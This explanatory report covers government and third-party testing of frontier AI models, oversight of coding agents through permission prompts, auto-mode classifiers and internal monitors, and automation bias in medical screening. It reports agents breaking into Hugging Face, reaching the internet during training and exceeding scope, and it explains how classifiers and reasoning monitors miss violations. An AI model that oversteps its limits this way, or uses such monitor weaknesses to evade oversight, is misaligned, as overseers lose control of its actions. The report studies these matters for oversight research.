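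Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) presented these as the models that might be withheld from AISI. Once a model is on sale, AISI can test it as any other customer can, and by October it had included Opus 5.5 in a study. AISI stood to lose the chance to find faults before the public did, and any special access the developers would have granted.

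A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the models went to partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the official as calling this the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless American testers had the model first.

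American reviewers have good reason to want to go first when a model can carry out long attacks on its own, since defenders need time to repair their systems. But if a developer gives outside testers three weeks before a launch and the American review takes two, the British testers have only one. The developer then has little time to fix any problems the British testers find, unless it delays the launch.

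AISI had already gone without access to one important model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had access. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ* reports that the company said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. The restriction is consistent with the White House request, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that the request was the reason for it.

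In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reports that the announcement did not name all the models. Politico had not listed Google among the companies that received the request, so access to Argon is weak evidence that the dispute was over. Narayan was very confident that AISI would be able to test the newest models, but he acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on any arrangement lasting.

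### The American centre

If American testers go first, their capacity matters more. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of the centre's parent institute was still filling in.

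CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has continued some public work, including the DualChem chemistry test with Scale AI in October, but that test does not show what the centre found in any unreleased model.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the arrangement think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It badly needs both, and OpenAI had also called for the centre to get more funding.

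Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings inconvenient for the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also objects to treating model safety as a national security matter. He thinks this favours secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing as long as CAISI publishes no assessments. Like AISI, the centre could publish a summary of each assessment that leaves out details that would help attackers. That would answer much of the criticism and still let the White House see the results early.

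### From the September pledges to four pilots

Private testers can sometimes get more access to a company than government testers. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. METR's *Featured Research* lists related work from March, an exercise in which METR attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents.

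Later that month, GovAI recommended that embedded work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also wanted assessments to cover at least how internal agents are monitored, what permissions they have, and how the models behave. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight in real decisions.

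OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, the day California sued the company. OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Scale and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would give it away | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
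| METR | Misconduct that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and possibly the monitors themselves | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; no agreed scope yet for the review of monitors |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of finished models catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help correct unwanted behaviour | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

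Together these projects will let outsiders examine much that they previously could not. Apollo and METR will have checkpoints and training records, so they can look for the kind of habit that OpenAI's training had encouraged before the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce will see raw reasoning and at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use.

The assessors still have far less access than employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships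 over time.

A more serious gap is that none of the four will chiefly check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to its cause and still let the test continue. An assessor who studied only the model would learn how the agents behaved but not why people let them continue. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, but its first assessment covers a single training run.

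### Money, questions and publication

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR also takes no payment for evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models. Refusing fees removes one motive to please a developer, but testers still have another, because they cannot do the work without access.

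Goodfire has a different relationship with OpenAI. The company's researchers will be the main readers of its findings, and thezvi compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps to correct a model is less well placed to judge it independently.

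Each project starts from an agreed scope, so OpenAI has a say in every assessor's questions. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Apollo must keep to agreed models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Transluce can ask for more access during its project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got and how this affected its conclusions, so a refusal would at least become public.

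Apollo's staff can freely question only employees whom OpenAI has approved. Suppose 5 of 500 employees know about a problem and an assessor may talk to 50. If she picks the 50 at random, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). She can do better by following leads from one person to the next. If the company picks the 50, she can't calculate the chance, because the company may leave out those who know. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to others. That reduces the problem, but the company still learns whom they want to see.

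OpenAI has some reason for caution, since AI companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. Thezvi reports that three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report later lost their jobs at OpenAI, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. But he thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other staff from talking to assessors. The three researchers argue that the new terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

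The assessors can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence they publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

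Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, so the public would not learn from Transluce about a dangerous fault in one of them. These internal models are often the most capable a company has. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee.

That committee is the closest any announced assessor comes to influencing a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee can delay a launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The announced terms give the assessors no such power, so a warning from them would stop a release only if the committee or OpenAI's leaders acted on it. Transluce expects to study how test results affect release decisions only in a follow-up project in early 2027.

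Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concludes that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say over much of its scope. This is a fair objection to calling these pilots audits, but a weaker reason to dismiss their findings, since an assessor can find a real fault within a scope the company chose. A report that finds no faults deserves more suspicion, because readers would need to know what the assessor was not allowed to examine.

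### What developers must allow

OpenAI links the pilots to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. A narrow assessment might satisfy the accord but fall well short of Altman's pledge.

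American states can compel more than the accord does. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any. Illinois plans annual audits, which would make outside review mandatory, and California plans a register of auditors, which could help developers and the public find reviewers. But an annual audit can miss a great deal. About six weeks passed between the day OpenAI's staff first saw agents on an unauthorised message board and the break-in at Hugging Face. GovAI's proposal for continuous work with quarterly reports fits that pace better.

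OpenAI wrote its safety framework partly to meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter generally agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, but there are exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when it cannot tell from a developer's documents whether the model complies with the law, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,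 whichever is higher.

With these powers, the Commission can demand access that OpenAI's assessors have to negotiate. But the Act mostly applies to models that a company puts on the European market and largely exempts research and testing before that point. It may therefore not cover a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never meant to release. Developers also don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the Commission could recall it only after people had started using it.

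## Permission prompts in coding agents: how much people check

Once a model is on sale, its users do much of the work of supervising it. Coding agents provide the best record of how people do this, because they ask permission before risky actions and the software can log every answer. Most published figures come from Anthropic and concern its own coding agent, Claude Code.

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files freely but needs the user's approval before it changes a file or runs most commands. The prompt shows the proposed action, so users can stop a harmful command, provided they read the prompt.

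### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97%. The company sees such rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who get many similar requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a user who checked every command and refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.9%. Users are also willing to say no in other situations, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work.

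Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

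The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its own product, and nobody has yet repeated the study independently. Even so, the catch rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be a strong defence.

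Many users also switch prompts off. By June 2026, 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let almost any command run without a prompt. Some of them probably did not intend this. A rule that allows all Python programs looks narrow, but a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The 97% figure covers only prompts that users still see, so it leaves out many actions that nobody reviews.

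### Do experienced users supervise less?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Blockchain News reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Over three months, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

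One interpretation is that people supervise less as they grow used to the agent. The other is that they supervise better, ignoring routine commands and stepping in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch reports that interruptions are more frequent during complex tasks, which favours the second.

The settings may explain part of the increase in interruptions, though. A user who approves every command can stop the agent by refusing the next one, so she has little need to interrupt. Someone who has turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may just have been changing the settings to suit preferences they already had.

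Researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions each group stops to settle the question, and neither approval rates nor interruption rates measure that. The answer probably depends on the kind of mistake. An experienced user who watches the overall direction of the work can notice that the agent has spent ten minutes on the wrong problem, but she can't interrupt a command that deletes a database in under a second. She has given up the prompt that would have let her block such a command, though if people who click through prompts catch only one dangerous command in seven, she has lost less protection than it seems.

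### An example with 200,000 prompts a day

Suppose 1,000 developers each see 200 prompts a day, and one in 1,000 prompts is for a harmful action. Together they are asked to approve 200 harmful actions a day, and if they catch half, 100 still go ahead. Each developer is asked to approve one only about once every five working days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless actions.

Companies can try to reduce the number of prompts, improve people's attention, or limit what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because commands could run freely inside set boundaries. The table applies that figure to the example.

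| Change | Harmful actions that people review | Share they catch | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Attention as poor as in Anthropic's experiment | 200 | 13.6% | 173 |
| Better attention | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 84% fewer prompts, removed at random | 32 | 50% | 184 |
| 84% fewer prompts, all of them for harmless actions | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| A hard limit that blocks 84% of harmful actions | 32 | 50% | 16 |
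| The same limit with better attention | 32 | 80% | 6 |

Removing prompts at random makes things worse because the actions behind them then run unchecked. Removing only the harmless prompts has no direct effect, but it gives people more time to check the rest. Checking 200 prompts at ten seconds each takes 33 minutes. A developer with 32 prompts could spend a minute on each in about the same time, which might move her from the 50% in the second-last column towards 80%.

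The hard limit helps the most because it works even when nobody is paying attention. The 84% figure in Anthropic's report refers to prompts, and the company did not measure how much harm its sandbox prevented. That depends on where the dangerous actions happen. A sandbox around a project folder protects everything outside the folder, but the agent can still damage the files inside, which developers can usually restore from earlier versions.

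Anthropic's sandbox restricts both the files that an agent can change and the servers it can contact. Each restriction depends on the other. A hijacked agent with an open network connection could send out any secret it can read, and one that can change system files may be able to remove the network restriction. In the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers, the passwords for the user's code repository stay outside the sandbox. A separate program adds them to a request only after checking, for example, that the agent is sending its changes to the permitted branch.

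Such limits take work to maintain, because each new tool may need its own settings and many tasks need some internet access. A capable agent may also find flaws in the services a sandbox leaves open, as OpenAI learned in July. But a limit that holds nine times in ten would still be more effective than the testers were.

### Approval by a second model

A company can also let another model answer the prompts. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Edits to project files and actions that only read information go ahead without a check. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites.

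The classifier first runs a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning about the case before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

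Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations. Otherwise an agent could persuade the classifier to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and tool outputs made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request.

In Anthropic's tests, the original version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Because there were only 52 real cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% is roughly 9% to 30%.

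If those rates held in the example of 1,000 developers, the classifier would let 34 of the 200 harmful actions through each day. It would also block about 800 harmless ones, so around five in six of its blocks would be mistakes. An agent can usually deal with a mistaken block by trying another method, but a person who received 800 false alarms might start to ignore them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly authorised overwriting the project's history. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in the UK institute's scope test, when it treated an automatic reply as permission to attack.

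In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the human testers saw. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their inattentive review to auto mode's classifier would have raised the total to just 89.6%.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is less conclusive. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

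Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode through hidden instructions, and every attempt failed. But even with the checks switched off, such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time. The classifier therefore had little to prevent, and the result is stronger evidence about the agents than about the classifier.

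Harder tests have exposed more weaknesses. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples of misconduct, and the classifier still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running computer systems, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never receives. The requests were far more ambiguous than ordinary ones, so the miss rate in daily use can't be inferred from the 81%. But editing a settings file can shut down a service, just as running a command can.

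On this evidence, auto mode is safer than permission prompts as most people use them, but less safe than careful human review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Code review when output doubles

Software teams can also catch mistakes later, during code review. The author of a change usually submits it as a pull request, which a colleague can read, question and approve before the change is added to the shared code. Coding agents make this check harder to keep up because they produce changes much faster than people can read them.

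He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. AI accounted for only part of that increase. The researchers' main estimate, from comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, was a gain of 1.46 times.

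The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while people approved about half without comment throughout. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

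These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. But the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

The merged code showed no obvious decline in quality. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of the total. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they rightly don't claim that quality held up.

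Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and the team notices and reverts half of them, for a revert rate of 1%. If the faulty share doubles to 4% while the share noticed falls to a quarter, the revert rate is still 1%. Less human review could cause both changes. Some faults also take a long time to appear, such as a security hole that nobody has yet exploited, or code so tangled that the next change takes twice as long. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers looked for a rise in such repairs within two weeks of AI-written changes and found none, though with their data they could not link a repair to the specific lines it fixed.

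The number of faults can also grow while the rate stays flat. As AI use increased, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, although total pull requests per developer rose faster. If each faulty change is about as harmful as before, users of the software encounter more faults, even if the average quality of changes hasn't fallen.

The company was unusually favourable to AI and paid for unlimited use, so its gains may be larger than most firms can expect. Reviewers are under strain elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 64% fewer comments per line than in early 2024 on pull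 requests that used AI, and 54% fewer on the others, some of which may have contained undetected AI-written code.

Volunteer projects seem to check even less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that nobody but the author reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI. Contributors with little previous involvement in a project got these changes approved faster than core members did, whereas core members got faster approval for work done without AI.

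Reading a pull request does not guarantee an independent judgement either. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. They warn that reviewers tend to accept the agent's own account of what its code does and why, which the agent submits with the code. Anthropic removes such explanations before its classifier judges an action. Companies could do something similar for human reviewers by asking them to read the code before the explanation, but this would take longer, and reviewers are already short of time.

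### Monitors that choose what a person sees

If people can't read everything, software can select what reaches them, as it already does inside the AI companies. Help Net Security reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was using a model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, typically about 30 minutes after the work. At Anthropic, several automated stages reduced the agents' activity to roughly thirty summaries a week for people to read, which is fewer items than a developer in the example above would see in two hours.

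A person who reads thirty summaries can think carefully about each one. But the monitor's designer has decided in advance what she will never see, and a warning may arrive after the code has been merged into the shared version.

OpenAI described a more elaborate system in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system starts with small classifiers that examine a model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious. A reviewing model then checks the agent's reasoning and actions. If this check raises concerns, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to test the evidence. Human responders receive the cases that may need intervention. The company's own coding agents skip the first stage, and the reviewing model checks them at the end of each turn.

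OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the first stage classified as harmless. Each problem the first stage misses has only a 5% chance of being sampled, so the sample is more useful for estimating how many problems that stage misses. If the reviewing model finds 10 real problems in the sample, the first stage probably missed about 200.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when an agent reached the internet in September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run still continued for more than two hours. OpenAI's Control Room is meant to shorten that delay.

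More monitoring can also cause approval fatigue among the people who do the monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, point to computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. In security monitoring centres, 71% of staff report burnout. Smaller companies may struggle to pay for monitoring at all. A bank that recorded every step its agents took would have to store and process a huge amount of data, some of it held by other firms.

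### What monitors can see, and why it may decline

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. They can judge this from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. A coding agent acts by running commands and changing files. Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, which can reveal a plan before they act on it.

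Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that monitors rely on in the institute's tests of unreleased models. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Written reasoning is the most vulnerable source of evidence. It is informative partly because models need it, much as a person needs paper for a long calculation, but a more capable model can do more of the work without writing it down. Future designs might reason mainly in internal numbers that people can't read. *Loss of Oversight*, a report the institute published in May and based partly on 25 expert interviews, records disagreement about whether such designs will become dominant. OpenAI has already found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

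The text can also mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's work in a simulation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The published account does not explain the difference or give the number of records compared. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses, which would fit Anthropic's decision to hide an agent's explanations from its classifier. Models from the same family may also share blind spots, so a monitor from another developer might have done better.

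In other experiments, reported in the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, a weaker model monitored a stronger agent better when it could read the agent's reasoning, and improved further with more computing time. Asking the agent follow-up questions and passing its new reasoning to the monitor also helped. Monitors therefore need testing on the agents they will watch, with and without the reasoning, and again whenever either model changes.

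Developers can preserve some monitorability by using a smaller model that reasons at length. The OpenAI paper found that such a model can match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But it uses more computing power overall, so a company would pay extra on every task, including the great majority in which the agent does nothing wrong.

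## Doctors working with AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

Most evidence on how people supervise coding agents comes from the companies that sell them. Medicine has stronger evidence because researchers have randomly assigned patients to care with or without AI and followed them for years. Researchers have also deliberately given doctors wrong advice, and measured how well doctors work without AI after getting used to it.

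### How MASAI divided the reading

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) because one may see a cancer that the other misses. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. There are also too few radiologists.

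The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to select which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

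Reading work fell by 44%. Dropping the second reader halves the work on an examination, so if the whole saving came from this, about 88% of examinations had only one reader. Detection was still higher with AI, at 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial would count AI-supported reading as no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20%, and the upper end of the interval is an 18% increase.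 Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for better detection is firmer. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. But most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. For every 1,000 women, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers, while only 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. Doctors may otherwise have found some of the other additional cancers later, when they were harder to treat, and some may never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached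 the lymph nodes. However, Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. No group relied on AI alone, so the trial cannot show how much the radiologists contributed to the AI group's results.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong prompt or to miss something because no prompt appeared. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied the first kind of error. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers chose a rating to show with each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

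| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group correctly read fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The correct suggestions probably raised accuracy too, so the gap between the columns may overstate how far the wrong ones lowered it below the radiologists' unaided level. The radiologists also knew that their answers would not affect any patient.

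Experience gave more protection in a smaller test with brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports results for scans on which AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of these scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

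Sánchez also describes a study of missing prompts, in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This result is the more worrying one for a system like MASAI's, because if the software gives a cancer a low score, one reader instead of two examines the images, and that reader may see no mark on them.

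### How both results can hold

Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when AI is wrong, while MASAI measured the average over all women, including those for whom the AI was right. If correct advice raises a radiologist's accuracy by 3 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 35, AI improves average accuracy as long as it is wrong in fewer than 3/(3 + 35), or about 8%, of cases. In Dratsch and colleagues' test, the AI was wrong in 30% of the 40 main cases, far more often than Sánchez would expect of a system in clinical use.

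The two kinds of advice also differed. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking closely at that spot, but a suggested rating doesn't show where to look, so MASAI's readers may have found it easier to reject bad advice. This explanation is less certain than the arithmetic because no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of advice under MASAI's conditions.

MASAI's result already includes any cancers its radiologists missed because they trusted the software. Those losses were evidently smaller than the gains. But the balance could be different with less accurate software, or with the same software used on a new type of scanner or a different population, so a hospital that buys such a system cannot assume it will get MASAI's results.

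### Detection without AI in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspected polyps on the live video. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without.

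Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who are used to AI perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

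Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was helping them. But the Polish study was observational, and more than the software had changed between the two periods it compared.

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have hurried. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect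 if those rates had been high partly by luck.

The results with AI add to the doubt. In the later period, the detection rate with the software on was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% from before its introduction. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference may be due to chance. Unaided examinations found about the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before and after (0.062 and 0.063), so the study gives no sign that doctors had started to miss more of them.

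### What later studies of skill found

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

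| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding a polyp had not changed significantly in either group by the end. For the experienced doctors, they were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the one in Poland, where the equivalent figure was 0.69, is therefore unlikely among these Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one is possible. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, which makes that group's result less reliable.

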